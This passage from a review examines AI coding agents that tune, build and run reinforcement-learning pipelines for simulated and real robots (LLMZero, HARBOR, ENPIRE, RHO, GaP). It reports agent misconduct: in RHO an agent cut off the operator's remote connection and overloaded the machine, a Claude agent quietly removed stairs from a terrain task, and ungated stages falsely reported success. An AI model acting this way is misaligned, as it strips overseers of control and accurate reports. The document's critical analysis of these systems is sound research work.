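In all of these comparisons, a training run is a single trial with fixed settings. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system, LLMZero, that can also intervene during training. It tunes the reinforcement learning of language models. One agent reads the learning curves, decides what went wrong and proposes new settings, and training resumes from a saved checkpoint. Every 15 minutes, another agent compares each run with the best so far and stops any that look hopeless. It stopped 62.1% of the runs, which saved an estimated 40 to 60% of the computing time.

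In a task about reading sheet music, a model tuned by an agent scored 82.2% on separate test questions, compared with 74.4% for random search. After the first stage of training, the model scored 70.0% on the validation questions. The agent then made the settings more conservative, and the score fell to 67.2%. Reversing most of those changes raised the score to 83.0%, and a final stage with more conservative settings raised it to 87.0%.

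Across four tasks, LLMZero beat grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of values, by a relative 6 to 15%. When LLMZero could not change settings between stages, its score on the music task fell to 72.8%, slightly below random search. The agent was therefore no better than random search at picking one fixed configuration, and its advantage came from changing settings during training. Removing early stopping left accuracy about the same but made the search more than three times slower.

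However, Fang and colleagues did not compare LLMZero with population-based training or Hyperband, which also change settings or stop weak runs partway, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires an agent that can interpret the curves.

Only some of this carries over to robots. PPO has a learning rate and a limit on the size of its updates, and an agent could adjust both during a robot's training. But LLMZero most often changed the penalty for drifting away from the original language model (in 12 of 13 transitions), and a robot policy that starts from random weights has no original model to stay close to. Early stopping also matters less when training is fast. A check every 15 minutes would save little time on ANYmal's 20-minute run, but it could save much more on a humanoid that trains for hours.

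### Choosing experiments rather than numbers

Tuning hyperparameters may not be the best use of an agent. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which two agents ran over 27 days. The agents could change the network's architecture as well as its numerical settings. In these runs, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and the settings within each architecture explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search over the same space.

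The 94% figure depends on which options the agents could choose from. Several used features from single images, which are poorly suited to video, and including bad options makes the choice of option look more important. The scores are also hard to reconcile, because the paper's list of best configurations stops at 0.9245. Still, the finding is consistent with Jaswal and colleagues' grid-world results, where no reward could make up for poor observations.

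*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured the wider skill of deciding which experiments to run. Its eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, have no list of settings to search. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU and is scored on test data the model never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each.

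The measure is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a ratio of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. This result is stronger than any in the hyperparameter comparisons, although it compares the model with people rather than search algorithms. Frontier models' ratios have also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 may understate what current agents can do.

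Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, and none of them involves a robot. Robot training often has neither.

### How luck inflates the best score

The best score in a hyperparameter search is partly luck, as it was for Jaswal and colleagues' winning pair on the robot arm, and simple statistics give the size of the effect. Suppose 16 settings are all equally good, with a true average score of μ, and that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. If each setting runs once and the results follow a bell curve, the expected score of the winner is

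μ + 1.77σ.

If sixteen configurations all have a true success rate of 70%, and measured rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best result will be about 79% on average, even though no configuration is better than the others. This overestimate grows with the number of trials, from 1.16 standard deviations for five to about 2.5 for 100. Given the spread between seeds that Liu and colleagues found for Eureka's robot-hand reward, the best of sixteen runs of that reward would score almost four successes above the reward's true average.

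Retraining the winning setting with five new seeds and reporting only their average, as Eureka does for its final reward, avoids this bias. The new average is unbiased because those seeds weren't used to select the winner. Including the original score would bring back some of the bias. Running four seeds of every setting during the search takes 64 runs instead of 21 and still leaves the winner's score about 0.9σ too high.

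Retraining the selected setting with fresh seeds corrects its reported score but does not guarantee that the search picked the best setting, so it is worth retraining the top few candidates. If the aim is to use one trained policy rather than to recommend its settings, fresh rollouts of that policy are enough.

Random search's score in AgentHPOBench rises from −0.034 on the last trial to 0.325 for the best of five. That rise must reflect some of this luck as well as real differences between settings, but Huai and colleagues did not retrain the winning settings, so the share due to luck is unknown. Agents face the same bias, and they can make it worse by finding a reason for a lucky result. An agent that keeps every change after one better run will collect useless changes, each with a plausible explanation.

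### Which to use for a robot

The choice between an agent and a standard search method depends mainly on how many training runs the laboratory can complete. At 20 minutes per run, as for ANYmal, 300 trials take about four days on one graphics processor. With that many trials and few settings to tune, TPE or CMA-ES should do about as well as an agent for less money. Each policy in Lee and colleagues' humanoid searches took six to nine hours to train. At that rate, 300 trials would take roughly 75 to 110 days, so good first guesses matter a great deal.

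An agent is also the better choice when the problem may lie outside the hyperparameters, for example in a missing observation or a bug in the reset code. For a long search over numerical values, current evidence favours having the agent choose which hyperparameters to tune, their ranges and the first few trials, then letting a conventional optimiser continue. A laboratory can check whether the agent is worth its fees by giving random search the same number of runs, then retraining the best configuration from each with the same number of new seeds.

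## Can an agent run the whole pipeline, from simulator code to trained policy?

Before anyone can tune hyperparameters, somebody has to build a working simulated task and training script. In HARBOR, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, agents do that work as well. A user names a simulator and describes a task. Agents then install the software, write the task, reward and training code, randomise the physics and tune the algorithm. This worked in simulation for most of the tasks that Li and colleagues tried, but it relied heavily on knowledge that people had written down beforehand.

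### How HARBOR divides the work

An agent working alone on a long job may lose track of earlier decisions, repeat failed attempts or declare success too soon. HARBOR's harness is meant to prevent this. A main agent only plans and coordinates, handing each stage to a specialised agent. The specialised agent starts with an empty context, receives the files and notes for its stage and returns a short summary.

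| Stage | What the agent produces | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Set-up script and software environment | The package loads and the GPU is detectable |
| Simulator survey | Notes on the simulator's tasks and functions | Random actions run, give finite rewards and produce a valid video |
| Task | Scene, actions, observations, resets, ending rules | The robot moves as commanded; resets and observations have the right values |
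| Reward | Reward code and a history of its versions | The terms combine to the total at every step; the trained policy reaches a target success rate |
| Training code | Scripts for training, evaluation and video | A training step runs, metrics appear and the video shows movement |
| Domain randomisation | Randomised parameters and their ranges | Each value differs from its default by the sampled amount, also after a reset |
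| Tuning | Tuned settings and learning curves | The tuned settings beat the defaults |

An agent's context disappears when its stage ends, so it has to save whatever later stages need in shared files. The reward agent, for example, keeps a history of every version of the reward it tried and a hand-over note listing the current terms. People can read and correct these files, then restart from the last stage that passed. They can also edit the gates, which are defined in structured English rather than code.

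For reward design, domain randomisation and hyperparameter tuning, the main agent launches several trials at once. Each trial has its own directory, so the agents cannot overwrite each other's work, and the bulky logs and videos stay there. The main agent receives only a summary of each trial, which it uses to choose the next change. After each round, it writes short notes on what worked and what failed. HARBOR tags these notes by simulator, task and algorithm so that later agents can find them, and stores them with templates, reference code and rules of thumb from human engineers.

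### A failed gate and its repair

Suppose the policy will control a robot arm by outputting small changes in the gripper's position. Before the task agent may write the observations, a gate sends random actions to the simulated arm and checks that each action produces the expected target position and that the gripper then reaches it. If the first check fails, the fault is probably in the code that interprets actions. If only the second fails, the likely causes are the motor controller, the physics or the calculation that converts gripper positions into joint angles.

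In an invented example, an action should move the gripper 2 cm to the left. The target moves 2 cm, but the gripper moves only 0.5 cm because the simulated joints are too soft. HARBOR sends the task agent the name of the failed check, any error message and the two distances. The agent stiffens the joints and the gate runs again. If the code passes, HARBOR saves it, adds the episode to its notes and moves on. If the agent reaches its fixed limit on attempts without success, HARBOR marks the stage as unresolved and the main agent asks the user for help.

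Without this gate, the soft joints might have been noticed only after hours of training, when the policy failed to learn, and an agent could easily have blamed the reward. However, passing the gate shows only that the simulated arm follows its commands, not that the real arm would move the same way or that the task is the one the user had in mind.

### Four tasks in four simulators

Li and colleagues gave HARBOR four manipulation tasks to build in each of four simulators. For the stacking task, the user supplied a model of the robot arm and described the layout of three 4.5 cm cubes on a table and the order in which to stack them. The user also supplied the task metric, which required a stable tower with no cube touching the robot.

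The table gives the success rate in simulation, averaged over five seeds with 4,096 rollouts each, followed by the number of successes in ten trials on a real robot.

| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | mjlab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5%, 5 | 93.6%, 6 | 93.5%, 6 | 22.1%, 1 |
| Put a cube in a drawer and close it | 93.9%, 6 | 64.8%, 4 | 78.1%, 4 | 12.2%, 0 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100%, 8 | 100%, 8 | 94.4%, 8 | 100%, 2 |
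| Grasp an object with a robot hand | 96.7%, 9 | 93.2%, 7 | 97.0%, 7 | 0%, 0 |

Excluding mjlab, the policies succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 65% on the robots. That is a respectable result for generated code, but ten trials per policy is a small sample. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%.

People did much of the work of deploying the policies on the robots. They built the camera system that tracks the objects, connected the policies to the robots' controllers and recorded the real movements that HARBOR used for system identification. HARBOR adjusted the randomisation ranges using human feedback.

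Policies trained in mjlab succeeded in only 3 of 40 real trials. HARBOR had struggled to find physics parameters for this simulator, which is consistent with the poor results on the three tasks that mostly failed in simulation too. That difficulty does not explain the poor result on the box task, where the simulated physics was probably stable but wrong.

HARBOR's gates could not reveal such an error because they run inside the same simulator. In their survey of agents that write programs for robots, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude from these results that the simulator and its training set-up affect both learning and transfer. An extra gate could run each policy in a second simulator before it is used on the robot. HARBOR had already built the box task in three other simulators, so this check might have exposed the problem with little extra work.

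### Better search, or better advice?

Li and colleagues also compared HARBOR's reward design with Eureka and REvolve on the IsaacLab tasks. All three systems used the same Claude Opus model, had the same time budget and wrote rewards for the same finished task code.

| Task | HARBOR | REvolve | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cube in drawer | 93.9% | 36.3% | 0% |
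| Lift box | 100% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Grasp object | 96.7% | 95.5% | 93.5% |

The systems did about equally well on the two easier tasks. Feedback on the robot's behaviour helped on the drawer task. HARBOR and REvolve both detected that the robot was not lifting the cube high enough and was hitting the drawer. Eureka's training statistics did not show this, and its search got stuck.

The stacking result is less informative about the search methods, because HARBOR had human-written advice on long tasks and Eureka and REvolve did not. HARBOR used the advice to build a reward in stages, with each stage switching on only after the robot had completed the one before. Eureka and REvolve had to find this idea through search. A fairer comparison would have put the same advice in their prompts. BIRD, a separate study described by Li, Luo and colleagues, re-ran six published reward-design methods with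 matched budgets. REvolve led on most of BIRD's benchmarks, but most of the other differences were within the margin of error. This is some reason to suspect that the advice, rather than a better search, produced most of HARBOR's lead on stacking.

Stored notes also cut the search for the stacking reward from four hours to 30 minutes in a second run. But the second run repeated the same task, so the notes may have contained most of the answer. A related but new task would be a better test of whether HARBOR learns from experience.

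### Tuning against default settings

Li and colleagues tested the tuning stage on 12 other simulated tasks, each with the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3. They compared settings by the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final score. HARBOR matched or beat the default settings on 11 of the 12 tasks. On the other, in which two robot hands close a door, SAC scored 1.7% lower after tuning. HARBOR's settings also lowered the final score in two cases, PPO and TD3 on a block-stacking task.

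The average improvements were 1,300% on the IsaacLab tasks, 238% on walking tasks and 12% on tasks for two robot hands. One cube-lifting task inflates the IsaacLab average because its default scores were slightly below zero, so any real learning gave an enormous percentage. Without that task, the average is about 325%.

Some of the defaults may have been easy to beat. The SAC and TD3 settings came from earlier work on a related algorithm, not from the developers of these benchmarks. HARBOR could also choose settings that took up to twice as long to train as the defaults. Li and colleagues did not compare HARBOR with random search or TPE, so the experiment shows that an agent can do the tuning, but not that it does so better than a standard search program.

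### What each part of the harness contributes

Li and colleagues removed parts of HARBOR one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used a simple cube-pushing task in ManiSkill and ran each of five stages ten times with Claude Opus 4.7. The "bare agent" had no harness and did everything in a single context. The time and cost are for one pass through all five stages.

| Configuration | Successful stages (of 50) | Reward design (of 10) | Tuning (of 10) | Minutes | Cost |
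|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HARBOR | 48 | 9 | 9 | 44 | $71 |
| No separate agents or parallel trials | 46 | 8 | 8 | 83 | $131 |
| No gates | 41 | 6 | 6 | 33 | $80 |
| No stored experience | 32 | 2 | 4 | 54 | $120 |
| Bare agent | 29 | 3 | 5 | 186 | $182 |

The gap between 48 and 29 understates the full system's benefit, because a user needs all five stages to succeed in one run. If failures at different stages are independent, the full system would complete the pipeline in 81% of runs and the bare agent in about 4%.

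HARBOR is the cheapest configuration only because of an adjustment to the costs. Two of the configurations cannot run trials in parallel, so Li and colleagues multiplied those configurations' time and cost for reward design and tuning by four to represent four trials in a row. Without this adjustment, the bare agent still costs more than HARBOR, at about $92, but the version without separate agents costs slightly less, at about $69. The adjustment is reasonable if four trials are necessary.

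Removing the stored experience reduced performance the most. That experience included human-written templates, reference code and advice, as well as notes from earlier runs. Without it, the harness still had gates and parallel trials but was no better than the bare agent at designing rewards or tuning. The agents had to work out for themselves, among other things, how ManiSkill resets its robots and handles time-outs, a common source of errors in training code. HARBOR may therefore perform much worse in a simulator for which nobody has written such material.

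HARBOR's gates detected errors that looked like successes. Without them, the training-code stage reported success all ten times, but the program that should have recorded videos produced no frames. Later agents need those videos to judge how the robot behaves. The program exited normally, and inspecting the code did not reveal the fault either. HARBOR's usual gate detects it immediately by rendering a video and comparing its frames.

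Li and colleagues also include a table for a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which HARBOR again completes 48 stages and the bare agent only 18. These figures appear to be projections from the Opus results. The times are the Opus times multiplied by about 1.15, the costs are the Opus costs multiplied by 0.32, and Li and colleagues explain how much they lowered the success rates. The table is therefore not evidence that the harness makes up for a weaker model.

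### Newer agents need less help

Opus 4.7 is no longer a strong baseline. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer agents on robotics engineering, using general coding tools instead of a special reinforcement-learning harness. In one group of tasks, the agent had four hours and one GPU to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy one of five 20-second human movements: dancing, fighting, falling and getting up, running, or sprinting.

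The agents submitted their policies for a hidden test in a different version of the simulator, with altered physics, noisy sensors, delays and pushes. The score, out of 100, depended mainly on how closely the robot followed the movement and how long it stayed upright.

| Agent's model | Score | Time without falling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.9 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8 | 93% |
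| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 68.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6 | 51% |

The score more than doubled between Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, and Opus 5, which it released in July. A bare agent today would probably do much better on HARBOR's cube-pushing test than Opus 4.7 did.

The humanoid tasks cover less of the pipeline, though, because Ma, Gao and colleagues supplied a working simulation, a reference version of PPO and the scoring method. The results also come from only one run per movement. The simulation used the same family of physics software as mjlab, where HARBOR failed at three of its four tasks. This suggests that HARBOR's difficulty was in setting up the physics rather than in training a policy once the physics worked.

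### Seventy experiments on a walking robot

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a much looser arrangement, without fixed stages or gates. Claude worked in a general coding environment on a computer with four GPUs to train a simulated four-legged robot, the DHAV1, to follow commanded velocities over rough ground. A person gave broad instructions, such as to tune two kinds of policy or to consult existing code for the terrain. Claude read the logs, hypothesised what was wrong, edited the code, launched runs and stopped unpromising ones. By March 2026 it had run more than 70 experiments in 14 waves.

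Claude's most useful work was on a fault in the simulator, which kept freezing partway through training. Claude first varied the training curriculum, the robots' starting positions, the memory settings and the number of simulated robots. Using fewer robots delayed the freeze but did not prevent it. In the sixth wave, Claude compared types of terrain. The simulator froze repeatedly on mixtures containing boxes or stair-like steps, but ran to the end on one made only of bumps and slopes. Claude removed the boxes and stairs and used the smoother terrain in the later waves.

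This change was sensible if the aim was to get training to run, but it made the task easier. A robot trained without steps may be useless in a building with stairs. Anyone who had asked for a robot that could handle rough terrain would need to know about the change, because the later reward curves would not show it.

The diagnosis also seems incomplete. Khandelwal and Gupta report that only 30 to 50% of runs finished in the waves after the terrain change, and that no wave had every run finish until the eleventh. Boxes and stairs evidently contributed to the freezes, but something else must have caused some of them.

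Once longer runs were possible, Claude worked on the reward, copying four terms from another project, including one for a regular diagonal gait and one for left-right symmetry. The first weights were so harsh that every attempt ended with the robot's body on the ground. More moderate weights worked. The average reward reached 116.3 in the eighth wave, compared with about 7 to 10 in the first, which Khandelwal and Gupta describe as roughly a 16-fold increase.

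That number means very little, because the reward had new terms and new weights, which put the two scores on different scales, and the ground had become easier. The early score also came from a policy trained with a method called HIM, and the later one from a policy trained with ordinary PPO. Khandelwal and Gupta themselves warn against comparing total rewards between configurations. In one of their experiments, raising the weights on velocity tracking increased the reward from 153.4 to 174.1, but the robot followed its commands less accurately.

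Velocity error, the gap between the commanded and actual velocity, is a better measure because it does not depend on the reward weights. The best value fell from 0.38 in the third wave to 0.29 in the eighth and 0.263 in the twelfth. Only the last two values come from runs on similar terrain, and the drop between them is 9%. Some of that drop may come from longer training, since the run that reached 0.29 had completed about half as many updates as the run that reached 0.263. Survival is a poor measure by itself, because the HIM policy stayed upright through most attempts by standing still.

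Khandelwal and Gupta say that five runs reproduced the best result, but they name only three. The original run and the last repeat have identical rewards (153.4) and velocity errors. Runs with different seeds would almost certainly differ slightly, so these were probably repeats with the same seed. They show that the computation is repeatable, but not that the settings work reliably. The runner-up configurations had errors of 0.266 and 0.271, close enough that chance could have decided which configuration came first.

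The study used no physical robot and did not compare the agent with a human engineer. It does show that an agent can keep a difficult project going for dozens of experiments, and that someone should check which obstacles the agent removed from the task.

### What other systems leave to people

*Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) automates less of the pipeline. People supply a task description and a working simulated environment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first rewrites the observations, actions and reward, then chooses the learning algorithm, network and hyperparameters. After each training run, it receives a summary of the results and tries again, usually five times per stage.

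On four simulated walking and hopping robots, Agent² beat the default settings of XuanCe, the library it was built on, in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest reported gain, 55% for a four-legged robot trained with TD3, is calculated from a default score of 3,854. Elsewhere, Wei and colleagues list the same library at 4,823 on this task, which would make the gain 24%. Another library, Tianshou, scored higher than Agent² in two of the 12 comparisons. The first stage of Agent², which rewrites the task, helped in 83% of the cases tested, and the second helped in 67%.

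*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) starts one step earlier, with only a written description of the task. It uses a chain of GPT-4o agents to extract the goal, the possible actions and the constraints, turn them into equations, and write both the simulation and the training code. The five test tasks were small and did not involve realistic robots. For three of them, the agents had to write a new simulation. They succeeded in 45% of 20 attempts at scheduling a wireless network, 45% at planning drone deliveries on a grid and 30% at managing stock. GPT-4o alone succeeded in 20%, 10% and 5%.

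On the wireless task, A-LAMP described the problem correctly and wrote working code in all 20 attempts, yet more than half of them failed to produce a good policy. An attempt can also succeed despite a mistake in the problem description. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the printed output of a successful attempt includes the constraint that the cart's speed must never be negative, which would stop it from moving left. The error did no harm because the agents used a standard simulation that people had already written. It could have ruined the policy if the agents had written a simulation from that description.

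People still made important choices for A-LAMP. They chose the learning algorithm and wrote descriptions that included most of the necessary numbers, down to the cost of each item in stock. An agent could also ask a person for clarification if it was still unsure of its output.

HARBOR's gates are automatic, but a company may want people to make some of these decisions. NVIDIA's tutorial *How to Train a Cross-Embodiment Robot Navigation Policy with AI Agents* (August 2026) describes a workflow in which they do. It starts with a navigation policy that already works on another robot, then uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that corrects the first one's actions for a new robot or building. The example is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a simulated warehouse.

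A coding agent checks the installation, prepares the scene, starts the training, investigates failures and compares saved versions of the policy. It has to stop for approval at three kinds of gate:

- **The scene.** For a newly generated scene, a person inspects its shapes, scale and collision surfaces before the agent registers it.
- **A trial with one robot.** A person confirms that Spot appears in a valid place, receives camera images and responds to commands without falling or passing through objects.
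- **The trained policy.** The agent tests the original and corrected policies with the same seeds, starting positions and goals. A person reviews how often the robot reached its goal or fell and how long it took, then decides whether to package the new version.

The agent also needs permission to change the reward, the training settings, the scene or the installed software. When something breaks, a separate diagnostic tool can inspect the system but cannot alter it. According to NVIDIA's *Agentic skills*, when the robot is a new type, the agent shows the proposed code changes and waits for confirmation before applying them. Under such rules, Claude would have had to ask before removing the stairs from the DHAV1's terrain.

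NVIDIA gives no success rates for this workflow and doesn't say how much time it saves. The tutorial leaves each project to set its own required success rate, and it ends before the policy runs on a physical robot.

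## Can agents run the learning loop on physical robots, and do they still choose reinforcement learning?

HARBOR used real robots mainly to test policies that had finished training. To run the whole loop on hardware, an agent needs several things that a simulator provides automatically. A simulator resets the scene with one function call, gives the exact position of every object and lets an arm hit the table without damage. It is also much faster. One real robot would need 34 days, not counting repairs, to do the walking that Rudin and colleagues simulated in under 20 minutes.

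In most laboratories, people put the objects back, judge each attempt and watch for collisions, so the research can go only as fast as they work.

### Building a task that resets and scores itself

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave much of this work to coding agents. NVIDIA ran the project with two universities, using eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, one graphics processor and its own agent. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and fastening and cutting zip ties.

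Before any policy starts learning, the agents write code that keeps the robot safe, resets the scene and decides whether an attempt succeeded. People assess this code and the agents revise it. The code then stays fixed, so the agents that improve the policies can call it but can't raise their scores by editing the success check.

The safety code limits where the arms may go and how they may move. An attempt that breaks a limit counts as a failure and triggers a reset. The gripper closes with a limited force rather than to a set width, so a badly aimed pin makes the robot stall instead of breaking something. This protects against damage from a single bad attempt, but not against gradual wear from hours of repeated insertions.

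The reset is itself a small robot program. For the graphics card, it finds the motherboard and slot in the camera images, grips the card, checks the grip from the motor torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. It can also vary the starting positions, which amounts to domain randomisation on a real robot.

For tasks that need precise contact, the reset leaves the robot at the start of the hardest part. In the pin task, the robot picks up a pin and holds it above the hole during the reset, so the policy has to learn only the insertion. This saves a great deal of robot time, but a success rate measured from that position covers only the last few centimetres of the job.

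### How an agent built the zip-tie detector

A person records a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and sets targets for the success detector's precision (the share of declared successes that are real), recall (the share of real successes that it recognises) and speed. The agent then writes and tests detectors on its own.

The zip-tie detector has to detect whether the strap has gone through the head. The agent used SAM3, an existing model that outlines objects named in a text prompt. It searched for prompts that picked out the right parts. It also cropped the images and used depth to remove the background. To meet the 150-millisecond limit, it converted the model to a faster format and processed several objects in one pass.

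The resulting program outlines the head and the strap in two camera views, one from above and one from the right. In each view, it checks whether a long enough piece of strap passes through the head. It then combines the two results, because a strap can appear to pass through the head from one angle when it doesn't.

Suppose each camera mistakes 10% of failures for successes, and the errors are independent. Requiring both cameras to detect a success reduces that rate to 1%. It also lowers recall, because if each camera detects 95% of real successes, both will detect only about 90% of them. The lower recall is usually worth accepting, since a policy trained on false successes learns to produce more of them, as Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-assembly robot did.

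Xiao and colleagues report the detector's speed but not its precision or recall. The agent could not train on the test recordings or alter the metric, but it could study the detector's mistakes on them. Choosing prompts and thresholds after seeing those mistakes still fits the detector to those recordings, so measuring its accuracy fairly would require a few minutes of new recordings.

### A team of agents on a robot fleet

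Once the environment works, each station's agent receives the same instruction, to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts. Each agent can read papers, edit the training code, run the robot and copy useful changes from the other stations through Git, a version-control system. It has unrestricted internet access and does not ask permission before running commands. Xiao and colleagues compared agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

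In the block-pushing task, the three agents wrote rules for the robot rather than training a network. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement vary from one attempt to the next.

On the pin task, the agents tried behaviour cloning (training a network to copy demonstrated actions), reinforcement learning and combinations of the two. The *ENPIRE* project page plots more than 80 ideas from one run, a few of which produced most of the progress. Adding demonstrations to the reinforcement-learning data raised the team's average best success rate by 3.8 percentage points, and penalising departures from the demonstrated actions raised it by another 10.8. Later changes, such as halving the batch size, each added about one percentage point.

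One version of the plot also shows a step of 12.5 points labelled "Re-evaluate", the largest of all. Testing a policy again doesn't improve it, so the curve includes changes in measurement as well as better policies. Since 12.5 points is exactly one eighth of 100, perhaps one of eight stations scored zero at first and 100% when retested. The curve is also an average of best scores, which can only go up.

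The agents used reinforcement learning here, but their instructions had named it as an option, and the researchers had supplied a working system that mixes human demonstrations into every training batch. Having demonstrations and starting at the edge of the hole probably explain how a policy could learn in hours what would otherwise take far more attempts.

More robots made the research faster but less efficient:

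| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Total station time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 hours, rising to 16 |
| Insert pins | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 hours, rising to about 5.3 |

Xiao and colleagues track this with Mean Robot Utilization, the share of research time in which a robot is running an experiment. It falls as the fleet grows, because the agents spend more time reading each other's work. Mean Token Utilization is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the models process per minute. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, and much faster at eight. A laboratory with idle robots and a deadline might accept lower robot utilization and higher token use, but one that pays for robot time might prefer a smaller team.

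People supplied the task descriptions, example recordings, detector targets, feedback on the environment and the basic training code. The acknowledgements also thank five people for operating the fleet, but nobody had to reset a scene or judge an attempt during the policy research. Some of the agents' experience carried over between tasks, as agents given a written summary of what had worked for the pins reached a high success rate on the graphics card.

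### What 99% means

The project page gives a "99% pass@8" success rate across the tasks it shows. Pass@8 usually means at least one success in eight independent attempts. Under that definition, the success rate p of a single attempt would only have to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99,

which gives p = 0.44. A robot that failed more than half the time would qualify.

Xiao and colleagues define success differently. Each rollout allows a fixed number of retries, here eight, and the policy can respond to each failure before trying again. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the 44% figure does not apply. A robot that corrects its aim after every miss could reach 99% with a first-try rate below 44%. Retries would not help if the robot always failed from some starting positions, so the result suggests that such positions are rare.

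The paper doesn't report how often the robot succeeds on the first try, which a factory would need to know because each retry takes time. Retrying also works only when a failure leaves the parts intact. A robot can retry a pin that missed its hole, but not a zip tie that it cut in the wrong place.

Fifty successes in a row also don't establish that a policy never fails. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50 attempts of any given test, and an agent that keeps testing gets several chances to do so.

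### Writing the controller instead

An agent can also skip the training and write the program that moves the robot. Kumar (2026), in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, had Claude Code do this for a simulated arm. The arm attempts the task under a Python controller. Claude then receives the code, a log of the attempt and images from key moments. It decides what went wrong and writes a new controller for the next attempt.

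Claude needed three calls to produce a controller that lifts a cube and two to produce one that puts a can in a bin. Both had a 100% success rate, although for the cube this means five successes in a row. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions and reached 91%.

The first seven stacking controllers never succeeded. Claude had been adjusting the arm's movements, but the failures came from the vision code, where a sign error shifted the cubes' estimated positions by 5 to 8 cm. Claude eventually reasoned that the arm's movements could not explain so large an error. It then found the wrong sign and a second fault in the camera geometry, neither of which a search over reward functions could have fixed. The success rate rose to 70% by the eleventh version.

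The last two versions raised success from 76% to 91% by using a separate offset for each cube and freezing the lower cube's estimated position once the arm began to place the upper one. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. Claude identified this cause but never found a way to prevent it. Kumar also tried OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.3 in place of Claude, and it solved none of the three tasks.

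This takes far less compute than a Eureka search, which trains a new policy for every candidate reward. Kumar did not train policies on the same tasks, though, and expects reinforcement learning to reach higher final performance where large-scale training is possible.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) broadens the search by having a coding agent edit a whole repository of controller code, test it in simulation and submit a new version. A program keeps the new version if it earns more reward than the version it was edited from on a small batch of attempts. The program also keeps older versions that are still the best at particular cases, so that the search does not narrow to one promising line. The final controller runs without an agent correcting it.

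On seven simulated tasks, the best repository succeeded in 490 of 700 trials, or 70%. One editing session with GPT-5.5 and no evolutionary search reached 30%. The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100 |
| Lift a cube | 98 |
| Stack cubes | 98 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 86 |
| Restack cubes | 54 |
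| Lift an object with two arms | 53 |
| Assemble a nut | 1 |

The search cost $2,821 in language-model fees. While editing, the agents ran candidate controllers 576 times in the simulator, not counting the scoring runs. RHO chose which versions to keep using the benchmark's own shaped reward, so it still depended on reward design that other people had already done.

This much freedom caused problems in an early run, when an agent told to stop hard-coding answers to individual trials instead cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer. Elmaaroufi and colleagues then isolated the agents from the scoring code and the rest of the machine. An agent with access to real robot arms needs at least as much isolation.

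### From popcorn to parcels

Act-Observe-Rewrite and RHO used only simulated robots. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested written controllers on real ones. Its system, Graph-as-Policy, is for jobs that a robot repeats with some variation, such as packing groceries. Agents build the controller as a graph whose nodes are skills, such as finding an object, planning a grasp or moving the arm. The connections pass data between skills and determine which one runs next. The skill library began with 51 skills.

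The agents can then test the graph in simulation, examine the failures and change the wiring, swap skills or edit short scripts. The program rejects any change that lowers success or speed on 100 new simulated cases. On a task where a robot cooks popcorn in a pan, the first graph succeeded 33% of the time. The agents changed the grasp planner, prompted the vision model to look for the pan's handle and adjusted where the arm put the pan down. Success in simulation reached 94% within 150 minutes. On the real robot, the controller succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

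It also filled 25 of 25 grocery orders, packed 28 of 30 items and made 121 of 130 USB-C cable insertions. Small error rates add up over repeated insertions, so the robot filled all seven ports in a row in only 6 of 10 attempts.

Like ENPIRE's pin task, the cable task requires precise contact, but Graph-as-Policy trained no policy for it. The robot touches the port and tries points on a 1 cm by 1 cm grid, looking for one where the plug moves more than 3 mm under a force of less than 10 newtons. It then pushes harder to finish the insertion. Each cable takes about 30 seconds. Search can evidently replace learning in at least some contact tasks.

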